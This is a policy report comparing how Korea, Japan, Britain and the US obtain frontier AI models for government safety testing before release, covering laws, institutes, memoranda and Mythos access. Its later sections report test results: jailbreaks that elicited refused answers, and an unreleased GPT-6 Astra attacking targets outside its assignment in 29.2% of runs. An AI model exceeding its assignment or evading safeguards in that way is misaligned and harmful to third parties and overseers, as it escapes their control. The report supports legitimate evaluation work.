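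Either way, the fine is tiny for a frontier developer. A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there if, for example, its total revenue in the previous year reached one trillion won. A company with that much annual revenue takes in the equivalent of the maximum fine in about 16 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million.

For now the ministry is hardly using these powers. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Jie reports a grace period of at least one year without investigations or penalties, which the government may extend. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, describes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or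 violations of human rights. The ministry can use that exception to respond to a disaster, but not to examine a model beforehand.

### Whether Korea has a channel for unreleased models

In August 2026, Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving and inspecting AI models before launch. This is almost certainly right if it means that the government cannot compel a company to submit a model. If a company in Seoul trained the fictional Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, it could legally refuse to give Korea AISI a version without the filter.

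If the ministry suspected that the company had never assessed Heron's risks, it could request the records and order the company to do an assessment. Ignoring that order could cost the company 30 million won. None of these steps would give the institute the unfiltered version or postpone the release. If Heron's maker were in California and had no Korean customers, the ministry would probably not even have the power to request the records.

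Korean law does not prevent a developer from voluntarily handing over a model for testing, so Money Today's statement is too strong if it means otherwise. A developer needs no statute to share a model, and the institute's tasks under Article 12 would cover the test. The institute had also been working for more than a year before the Act took effect. But in August Korea had no standing arrangement that settled in advance who receives the model, on which servers, with which safeguards switched off, and how long before launch. ENISA's long wait for Mythos showed how much time it can take to settle these questions without such an arrangement.

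Only the Assembly can legally require developers to hand over models, but the ministry and the institute could set up a voluntary procedure themselves. Korean developers would be the easiest to start with. In January 2025 the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said he would develop a system for managing AI risks with companies including LG, Naver and Kakao, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*.

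### The institute's record

By August 2026 Korea AISI had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after release. The ministry gave this figure to Money Today, which reported that the evaluations included tests of offensive cyber abilities. No company had ever given the institute a model to test for hacking ability before launch.

Forty-two is a large number for an institute that was less than two years old, but Money Today does not break the total down by type of test or level of access, so it is hard to judge the depth of the work. Sending a fixed set of questions to a chatbot can take an afternoon, while seriously testing whether a model can break into a network takes far longer. Even after release, the institute needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model without its safeguards.

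Testing after release can still influence a later launch. If the institute finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice when asked in Korean, the developer can correct the fault in the next version. Customers can also consider the results when choosing a product. But this works best for faults that persist from one version to the next. If a new version gained the ability to plan a cyberattack, it would reach the public before the institute had tested it.

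The best-known Korean case is Kanana, a model from Kakao, the company behind the country's main messaging app. Korea AISI published its evaluation of Kanana, although Kim had said in January 2025 that the institute would not disclose its results. One difficulty, he said, was that institutions used different criteria and tools, which made international standards an important task. With published results, other testers can see these differences by comparing their methods and trying to repeat the findings.

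When Money Today asked about testing before release, the ministry replied that governments and public institutions had very rarely evaluated commercial models and published the results. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had not done so at all.

The ministry's count of two for Britain looks too low. The same article describes a report UK AISI published on an OpenAI model that the institute had received before release and tested on a simulated company network. The ministry may have counted only evaluations of a particular kind, but it did not explain its method.

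Its broader point has some merit, because customers and other researchers cannot use results that a government keeps to itself. However, the institute could test a model privately before launch and publish the results afterwards, once the developer had dealt with any weakness that attackers might exploit. The ministry did not say whether it would introduce such a system. Money Today contrasted Korea with the United States, where it said that companies "must" submit unreleased models, but its own account describes only a proposal, which the White House had discussed with developers two days earlier.

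### The memorandum with OpenAI

Korea AISI and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding in 2026 on the safety of advanced models in high-risk fields. It builds on a broader agreement the ministry made with OpenAI in October 2025. Digital Today reports that they will share knowledge and good practice on evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They will also exchange technical information to develop tests suited to Korean language and society, and work towards evaluations that other countries can use.

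The institute can help OpenAI test its models in Korean. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer a similar one in Korean, particularly if most of its safety training was in English. Korean testers may also think of harmful requests involving local slang, law or politics that a foreign tester might miss. OpenAI gets a better test for an important market, and the institute learns how a frontier developer runs its own evaluations.

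Digital Today's account mentions no access to models, whether released or not. The two sides planned to settle specific tasks and a timetable in later talks, so they may still agree on access. OpenAI had already signed memoranda with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and it has given the American and British institutes models to test before release. This suggests that the company doesn't object in principle to such testing, but Korea may not receive the same treatment, especially since the US government restricted which foreigners could use the most capable American models in the summer of 2026.

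Working with a developer on benchmarks also has a drawback, because a test is less useful once the developer knows the questions. The institute can reduce this problem by developing the method with OpenAI and keeping a separate set of questions to itself. A test in Korean would be particularly worth protecting, because there are fewer alternatives than in English.

Kim Myung-joo said at the signing that evaluations in high-risk fields were becoming essential as AI affected critical infrastructure and security. Shared methods serve this purpose only if the institute also gets a model to test. Even a well-designed test of hacking in Korean government networks does little to prevent attacks if the institute first runs it on the day attackers get the model.

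### Whether to change the law

In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group with academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to consider improvements to the Act. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to examine whether the amount of training computation is still a sensible criterion, whether Article 32 should apply to models or to the products built on them, and who should bear the duties. The answers would also determine who would have to provide models for testing if the law required it.

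BSA wants the ministry to wait for the group's conclusions before it finalises the rules under Article 32. It argues that companies may otherwise build procedures for assessing risks and reporting incidents, then have to rebuild them when the Act changes. But the ministry has been working on these rules for some time, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes an earlier draft that appeared alongside the draft decree. Further delay would leave developers without detailed instructions for a duty that is already in force. The grace period also weakens BSA's argument, because a company that misjudges a new rule is unlikely to be fined for it soon.

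Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports critics' complaints that the draft decree defined high-risk AI too narrowly, leaving out some surveillance systems, and that penalties would start too late. A right to test frontier models before release would not address these complaints, which concern how companies use AI on people.

Before the Act took effect, ITIF instead proposed removing the computing threshold from Article 32 and amending Article 12 to authorise Korea AISI to evaluate AI systems after deployment. Korea AISI would test them in sensitive sectors, track failures and publish its findings. It has since done much of what ITIF recommended without the amendment.

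ITIF objects to the threshold mainly because computing power measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do or how people use it. Fine-tuning can make a model much more capable with little additional computation. More efficient methods also let later developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. ITIF adds that a threshold suited to language models may miss powerful models that work with images, while a lower one would catch many harmless systems.

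These are good reasons not to treat the threshold as a measure of danger. It is still useful before release, because a developer can calculate the figure while training the model. A rule based on dangerous abilities would require somebody to test for them before the rule could trigger any testing. Legislators could use computation to decide which models the institute may examine, and then base the required safeguards on the test results. They could also allow the institute to add a smaller model when there is evidence that it is unusually capable.

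ITIF argues for waiting until deployment because models behave differently in real use. A model that looks safe in a laboratory may fail in a hospital or a school, where people ask unexpected questions and rely on the answers. No test before release can fully reproduce these conditions, and ITIF is right that the state should keep monitoring models after launch. The argument is less convincing for abilities that a few people could use to cause great harm. If Heron can break into payment systems, the institute will learn little about that ability by watching ordinary customers use the model, and may not discover it until someone has carried out a successful attack.

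There are other reasons to leave the law as it is. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters in January that the law's purpose was to let people use AI with trust, not to stop its development through regulation. Korea is trying to build its own AI industry, and a compulsory test would delay Korean companies while officials learned how to run it. An institute with new legal duties might spend its time on routine checks of every qualifying model instead of studying the few that worry it most. Companies that now discuss their methods freely with the institute might become more guarded if it could report them to a regulator.

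A duty would be valuable chiefly when a developer has something to hide or is in a hurry, which is when the institute is least likely to receive a model under the present arrangements. Companies have offered none of the 42 models before release, which suggests that goodwill alone has not been enough, although the record does not show how often the institute asked. If it has rarely asked, the ministry should try a voluntary procedure first, but the case for compulsion is much stronger if companies have repeatedly refused.

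A Korean testing duty, like an EU reform, would need to require advance notice of each release and a minimum period for testing. The Assembly would have to specify which versions developers must hand over, including one without safeguards, and set rules to protect those versions from theft. The penalty would also have to be larger than 30 million won, since a developer could otherwise pay the fine and launch on schedule.

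The government could instead seek testing as a customer. The amended Act requires public bodies to give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and under the ministry's proposal the Korean AI promotion association would confirm that a product uses AI. A ministry choosing a model for its own staff could also ask the supplier to let Korea AISI test it first. A foreign developer that wanted the contract would have a reason to agree, but this approach would not cover models whose developers don't sell to the government.

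Foreign models are the hardest problem for any Korean duty. The ministry could fairly easily enforce a duty that covered only models developed in Korea, but this would burden local companies and miss most frontier models. If the duty applied to every developer that wanted to offer a model in Korea, an American company could launch at home and delay its release in Korea, leaving Korean defenders without a model that attackers abroad could already use.

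## Japan: a promotion law and an institute without powers

Japan's AI law contains no fines or corrective orders, and it places no special duties on the most powerful models. Japan's parliament passed it in May 2025, and its general provisions took effect on 4 June. Lawyers call it the AI Promotion Act, and it mainly commits the government to supporting research, computing facilities and training. Japan AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and in April 2026 the Cabinet Office judged that the institute could not yet evaluate models itself. Even so, the Japanese government and some banks had a version of Claude Mythos by early June, more than three months before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to a later version.

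### What the Act requires of developers

The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025, official English text from Japanese Law Translation) places the main duty on companies in Article 7, which covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in a business. These companies "must cooperate with the measures" that national and local governments take under the Act. Universities, other research institutes and citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. A company like OpenAI also does research, but it could hardly claim the weaker duty if it plans to sell the results.

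Article 7 covers companies that *intend* to provide a product, so it seems to apply before release. It would cover the maker of the fictional Heron while the model was still in training, without any dispute over when Heron reached the market. The text does not mention developers abroad, so it is less clear whether a company in California with no Japanese business has the same duty.

The duty to cooperate starts early, but the Act doesn't specify what a company must do, by when, or what happens if it refuses. Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for lawyers, concludes that the law imposes no specific obligations or penalties on businesses.

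A ministry could set up a testing programme and argue that the duty to cooperate requires developers to take part. It could base the programme on Article 13, which requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms and take other measures to ensure that companies develop and use AI appropriately. It could also cite the Act's basic principle of transparency in research and development. But if the ministry requested the unfiltered version of Heron and the developer offered the ordinary version and a meeting with its engineers, the ministry would struggle to show that the developer had failed to cooperate.

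Article 16 requires the government to follow trends in AI research and use in Japan and abroad, and to analyse cases where improper development or use has infringed people's rights. The government must then give companies and others guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures". The study of trends could include unreleased models, but the analysis of cases begins only after somebody has suffered harm.

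Article 16 does not oblige developers to answer questions. A ministry could read it together with Article 7 and argue that cooperating includes answering, but it could not penalize a developer for staying silent or answering falsely. The European Commission, by contrast, sets a deadline in its formal requests and can fine developers for misleading replies.

The government's plans for Article 16 concern products already in use. A paper on strengthening Japan AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), expects the institute to give technical support to inquiries into problems such as deepfakes, intellectual property infringement, and discrimination in education and hiring. Officials can investigate these problems by looking at what a product has done to people, but they would need access to an unreleased model to find out whether it can plan a cyberattack.

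The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers belong to. Under Article 25, it can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents, opinions and explanations. These agencies include the one that hosts Japan AISI, so ministers can ask for whatever the institute already knows about a model. The headquarters may also ask private companies for "necessary cooperation" if it considers this particularly necessary, but the article does not list documents or explanations that companies must provide. The Act does not mention access to a model, its weights or its source code.

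### Requests without a penalty

A company may still comply with a request it could legally refuse, especially if it fears bad publicity. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, another legal guide, says the government can publicly name a business that violates its obligations under the Act, although the Act does not expressly provide for this. An official outline on Japanese Law Translation lists "guidance, advice and announcement to business operators", which could mean naming a company or only informing the industry. The power to name a business therefore probably rests on the "other necessary measures" in Article 16.

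Naming could hurt a developer that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, because those customers would ask why it had refused, but it would matter much less to one with few Japanese customers. A named developer could also reply that it had broken no specific rule, since the Act does not require anyone to submit to a test. If the ministry named Heron's maker a week after launch, buyers would be warned, but the test would still not have happened.

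The government has more influence over developers as a customer and investor. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials should be able to use Gennai, the government's AI service, from May 2026. According to the Cabinet Office, she also promised to invest over one trillion yen in AI measures and ordered the development of Japanese general-purpose models for robots. As in Korea, ministries could make a test by the safety institute a condition of a contract, and they could do the same with grants. This would be easiest with Japanese developers that need public money, and the contract could require the test before release.

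There is little evidence that Japan has used this kind of leverage. When Takaichi met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2025, she thanked the company for working with Japan AISI, cooperating on government use of AI and helping to support start-ups. Nothing in the Cabinet Office's account suggests that any of these depended on another.

Industry regulators can also influence developers through their customers. On 22 May 2026, after Mythos appeared, the Financial Services Agency asked banks and other financial institutions to prepare for attacks using advanced AI. Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reported that the agency wanted top managers to treat the threat as a company-wide issue and to consider shutting systems down in advance if other defences might fail.

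The communications ministry had met telecoms companies, broadcasters and local governments the day before. Jiji Press's *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (2026) describes the meeting as part of a wider response that included a government package to strengthen the defences of 15 infrastructure sectors. These requests to potential targets of attack concerned defence rather than model testing.

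A financial regulator could go further and ask banks what independent tests their AI suppliers had allowed. To satisfy the regulator, banks would put the question to developers, who would have a reason to answer if they wanted the banks' business. But banks usually ask such questions when choosing a product, so this would rarely give officials access to a model before its release.

### An institute built to write guides

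Unlike Korea's AI Basic Act, Japan's AI Promotion Act does not mention the country's safety institute. The institute's role comes from government policy. According to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a 2024 innovation strategy defines it as the country's central institution for AI safety. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee the institute's host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute's secretariat has separate groups for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group SOMPO Holdings.

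The Cabinet Office compared the institute with its British and American counterparts in April 2026. The figures come from different years, so they give only a rough idea of relative size.

| Institute | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AISI | 31, some shared with other bodies | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028 | ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget |
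| UK AISI | More than 200 (September 2025) | 300 | £100 million at the start |
| CAISI | About 30 (2024) | 80 | $10 million in fiscal 2024 |

Takaichi set a higher target of 200 people, following the British model, but gave no date. The example of CAISI, the American institute, suggests that more staff will not be enough. CAISI had about as many people as Japan AISI has now, yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. It also had the advantage of being in the same country as the companies.

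The Cabinet Office wrote that Japan AISI lacked the research staff, money and other resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, whereas other countries' institutes had dedicated test facilities and computing power and examined frontier models in advance. Because of these shortages, it said, Japan AISI had produced only guides for companies and had not checked models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' political views.

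Other organisations did much of the technical work. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute, prepared data for making Japanese language models' answers safer, and Japan AISI supplied the data to other countries under its own name. The technology company NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information. This helps to explain why Japan AISI can list an evaluation tool among its achievements even though the Cabinet Office said the institute could not make one.

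One guide explains what to examine when evaluating the safety of an AI system, and another covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. According to Japan AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, in fiscal 2025 the institute extended the first guide to models that handle images or other media as well as text. It added detailed procedures and sample reports to the second after trying the method on a prototype. It also released the evaluation tool and its test data as open source.

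A Japanese hospital could use these materials to test whether a chatbot it buys gives dangerous advice. But Japan AISI would learn the result only if the hospital chose to share it. Published questions are also less suitable than unpublished ones for an official test of a frontier model.

Japan AISI appears to have no record of testing commercial models. The Korean science ministry told Money Today that Japan had published no evaluations of such models. That statement is not conclusive, but the Cabinet Office's assessment supports the same conclusion. Japan AISI may have run tests without publishing them, though these were probably limited, given what the Cabinet Office said about its equipment. Korea AISI was well ahead, with 42 models tested.

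Japan has had a larger part in joint testing with other countries. It is one of ten members of an international network of safety institutes, along with Korea, the United States, the EU and Britain, which coordinates the network. The Cabinet Office says Japan AISI leads the network's work on joint testing. An institute can lead this work without being able to test a frontier model alone, because the members can divide the tasks. Japan can contribute test data and people who can judge answers in Japanese.

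Joint testing can also show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model and, if not, why. However, membership of the network does not oblige any developer to provide a model. To test an unreleased model together, the institutes would need its developer to trust each of them with it, and the developer's government might object to sharing it with institutes in some countries. Models that are already public are the easiest to test jointly because they avoid this problem, but testing them comes too late to influence their original release.

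### The memorandum with Anthropic

Japan AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. Anthropic announced that it opened its first Asia-Pacific office, in Tokyo, the same week, and that Amodei met members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) there. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) says the two sides will exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate their models' abilities, limits and risks. They will also discuss future developments and explore tools and benchmarks that other countries can use.

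Neither this summary nor the Cabinet Office's account of the memorandum mentions access to Anthropic's models, before or after release. The Cabinet Office knew that such agreements can cover tests before release, because it describes CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as doing so. Japan AISI may have asked for the same and failed to get it, or it may have seen no point in asking for models it could not yet test.

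The April paper assumes that such agreements will eventually lead to testing. It plans for Japan AISI to examine whether people could misuse frontier models, starting with "new products" from companies that have signed memoranda. It is unclear from this phrase whether the institute would receive a product before launch or on launch day. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed memoranda with the institute, so both could be candidates, but the plan depends on their agreeing to the testing, which the Anthropic memorandum does not appear to promise.

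### How Japan got Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about six months after signing the memorandum, Japan was not among the first to receive it. The Japanese government got access mainly through its finance ministry and the US government. At a meeting on 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama that Japan's government and companies would have the model within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* reported that the three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, were expected to be included.

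On 15 May, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met Masaaki Taira, who leads the LDP's work on cybersecurity. According to Taira, Sellitto called Japan one of the most important countries for Anthropic and said the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks (Jiji Press's *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026)).

Access came about a week later than Bessent had promised. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was giving access to about 150 more companies and organisations in over 15 countries, and Katayama confirmed that these included the Japanese government and several financial institutions, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Large Japanese banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber shortly before. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest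 Anthropic AI model for security* quotes the cybersecurity minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, as calling the new access "a significant step forward".

The EU had also received an offer from Anthropic by then but was still negotiating the terms. The difference may be partly due to what each side wanted. The Japanese ministers spoke of protecting banks and other important systems. A bank can use Mythos under Anthropic's ordinary safeguards to look for flaws in its own software, and doesn't need a version that never refuses or access to the model's internal workings. Bessent's support must also have helped, since Washington strongly influenced which foreigners could use the model.

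Using a model for defence is not the same as evaluating it. A bank that finds 50 flaws in its payment software learns about its software and a little about what Mythos can do, but it does not measure whether an inexperienced attacker could use the model to break into another bank, or how easily someone could get round the safeguards. The press reports name the government and financial institutions as recipients, but not Japan AISI, and no Japanese evaluation of Mythos is publicly known. Access also came after Anthropic's restricted release in April, too late for a test to inform that decision. Nobody asked for a test before a wider launch either, though one might have informed it.

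Japan's position became less secure later in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the Japanese users could keep using the earlier version. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported on 27 June that American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

Japan also had to wait for the next version, Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it came out in September. If so, the memorandum and the company's promises of cooperation did not secure access at release for the Japanese ministries and banks that had received Mythos in June.

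### Plans for testing before release

Japanese politicians wanted pre-release testing well before Mythos. On 19 December 2025, an LDP subcommittee on AI published an urgent proposal to strengthen Japan AISI. The proposal's first goal was for developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or supplying them. The institute would at first work with other public agencies and private firms, and later do the testing itself. The second goal was to improve the institute's ability to test for cyberattacks.

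The word "commission" leaves the decision to the developer. The subcommittee wanted companies to come to Japan AISI because its tests were good and a favourable result was worth having. It proposed doubling the institute's staff to 60, bringing in officials from every ministry, and paying specialists more than civil servants earn. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute and help fund it regularly, which the Cabinet Office says would require a change in the law.

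Takaichi ordered a "drastic strengthening" of the institute the same day, and the government put ¥8.8 billion into a supplementary budget for it. This is about 23 times the previous year's supplementary budget for the institute, but some of it pays for research into robots that work alongside people rather than for testing models. Other parts cover tests in Japanese, safety checks for AI agents, and preparatory work on a dedicated facility for evaluating frontier models in advance.

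By April, the government was asking ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years. Five would write guidelines for industries such as health care and finance, or work on data quality and certification. Three would deal with AI security and national defence, and the others would mostly handle management and relations with foreign institutes. Japan AISI was separately recruiting researchers and engineers, who will matter more for testing because an official on loan can negotiate access to a model but probably can't design a test of whether it helps someone make a biological weapon.

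The timetable in the April paper is slow by industry standards. Japan AISI would build its test environment in fiscal 2026, which runs to March 2027, and move on to evaluations over the following two years. These would cover deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with making chemical and biological weapons. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. If Heron's maker offered Japan AISI an unreleased model in the autumn of 2026, the institute might have to ask a partner to do most of the testing.

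Mythos made the government more worried about cyberattacks but did not lead it to propose compulsory testing that summer. In June it published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, six months after adopting the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft called for closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers against risks such as misuse. A month earlier, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had urged a shift from arguing over "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust".

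Japan relies on cooperation mainly for economic reasons. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and it presents voluntary measures as Japan's alternative to the EU's binding rules. The Act aims to maintain Japan's ability to develop AI and make its industry more competitive. Officials trying to attract developers have reason to avoid a law that might lead a company to launch elsewhere first.

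Japan's dependence on American models gives it another reason not to rely on compulsion alone. A fine would not have given Japan access to Mythos 5 in June, because Anthropic could not have obeyed a Japanese demand without breaking the American order. Good relations with Washington had secured access a few weeks earlier. This argument is strong, but it does not apply to models that Japanese companies develop, or to an American developer that refuses for commercial reasons when its own government has no objection.

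Requiring developers to submit models would also achieve little while Japan AISI cannot test them. If the Diet had given the institute the European Commission's powers in 2025, it could have demanded a model but would have lacked the equipment to examine it. On this view, it makes sense to build the test facility first. The risk is that developers will then bring only the models they expect to do well.

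The government has kept the option of changing its approach. The April paper says that if regulation becomes necessary, Japan AISI should provide technical help in drafting binding law as well as guidelines. The Act requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and other social and economic changes. It sets no date for the review, so the government could begin one if a developer refused the institute access to a model, or could put the review off for years.

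## What voluntary testing has produced in Britain and the United States

Korea and Japan have no public record of tests before release, so the best evidence on voluntary testing comes from Britain and the United States, whose institutes have examined unreleased models since 2024. The institutes' work led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix several weaknesses, some probably before launch. No developer is publicly known to have postponed or cancelled a release because of either institute's findings.

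### How the institutes get models

UK AISI has no statutory right to see a model, so it has to give developers a reason to share theirs. The Decoder attributes the institute's early access to its safety tests and to its success in hiring researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped by salaries above the usual government rates. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that governments know a great deal about cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). A developer that shares a model benefits from that knowledge without having to hire the experts.

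In April 2026 The Decoder reported that UK AISI had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. So even a well-connected institute seems to have done most of its testing after release. It has since tested at least one more frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, before launch.

CAISI works under agreements with individual companies. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined, and the two earlier partners renegotiated their terms to fit the president's AI Action Plan, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The article describes these five companies as all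 the major American frontier developers, although Meta is not among them.

The agreements cover research and tests before and after release. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models not yet available to the public. That total does not separate long studies from brief checks.

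CAISI's position is less secure than one might assume from its list of partners. It has no permanent basis in law, and bills to give it one had not passed by May. Its director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, who lost the job within four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. Developers that give CAISI unreleased models have to trust that access to the results will not be decided for political reasons.

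A company is also less free to refuse testing when the government asking for it has other powers over the company. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company challenged it in court. Three months later the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A company in that position may hesitate to refuse CAISI access to a model, even though no law requires it to give access. Britain has no comparable powers over American developers.

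### Thirty days before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. A draft had asked for 90 days. Under the procedure described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that opts in lets the agencies review the model before other trusted partners receive it, and the agencies help choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

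The review comes before the trusted partners get access, so it would cover a restricted release like that of Mythos as well as a public launch. But because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether a developer failed to offer a model it should have. The agencies' influence over the choice of partners could also be abused. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the administration could use it against companies it was in conflict with.

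On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework for these reviews but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. On 4 August officials met executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. According to Money Today, they discussed access of up to 30 days for closed models that pose significant risks to national security. They also discussed an exemption for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

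The administration adopted a voluntary framework, but its details are unclear. The White House had still not published the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework probably keeps the 30-day limit, because that limit comes from the executive order. It may or may not keep the exemption for open-weight models.

An exemption for open-weight models would leave out the models that most need early testing, since nobody can recall weights once they are published. One argument for the exemption is that anyone can test an open-weight model after its release. Another is that a delay would burden American developers while their foreign competitors published freely.

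UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so thirty days would be a clear improvement. But thirty days is the maximum, and a developer that offered only three would still count as participating.

### What the tests measured

The British and American institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. They had examined the biological, cyber and software abilities of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and compared it with the previous version and two OpenAI models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the upgraded model completed 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level, but 36% of those at cybersecurity apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, though it beat them on some when it could use bioinformatics software.

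The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the model should have refused, so at least some of the testing was done with safeguards on. Anthropic released the model anyway. The institutes noted that the weakness was consistent with earlier research on AI systems, and a developer has little reason to hold back its product over a fault that every competing product shares. The results appeared about four weeks after the public began using the model.

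By 2026 UK AISI was running a more demanding cyber test, a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. The institute uses it because separate exercises do not show whether a model can complete a long attack. It estimates that a cybersecurity expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 stages. Money Today reports that an OpenAI model, which the institute received before release, completed them in two of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten in April 2026.

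Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate (by Wilson's method) runs from about 6% to 51% for two successes in ten, and from about 11% to 60% for three. The low scores are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker who succeeds one time in five, and can try ten times without the defenders noticing, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

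Real defenders might well notice an attack by Mythos, and UK AISI said it could not be certain that the model would succeed against well-defended systems, though it considered Mythos a significant advance on its predecessors. The institute published this assessment the week after Anthropic announced the restricted release. The public findings came too late to affect the first group of users, but they could still affect a wider launch. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute had already acted on what it found.

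UK AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute ran the unreleased model in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment through the software supply chain (the outside software an organisation depends on). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this in 6.3% of runs.

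The classifiers in the customer product might have stopped some of these attacks, but a developer would still want to know that the newer model went beyond its instructions more than four times as often as the older one. UK AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. OpenAI may have received them privately before then, but customers had to decide without them whether to use Astra.

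| Model | Tester | Tested before release | Safeguards | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US institutes | Yes | On for at least the jailbreak tests | 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks |
| OpenAI model described by Money Today | UK AISI | Yes | Not given by Money Today | Full network attack in 2 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Results came after the restricted release | Not given by The Decoder | Full network attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
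| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Yes | Cyber classifiers off | Attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs |

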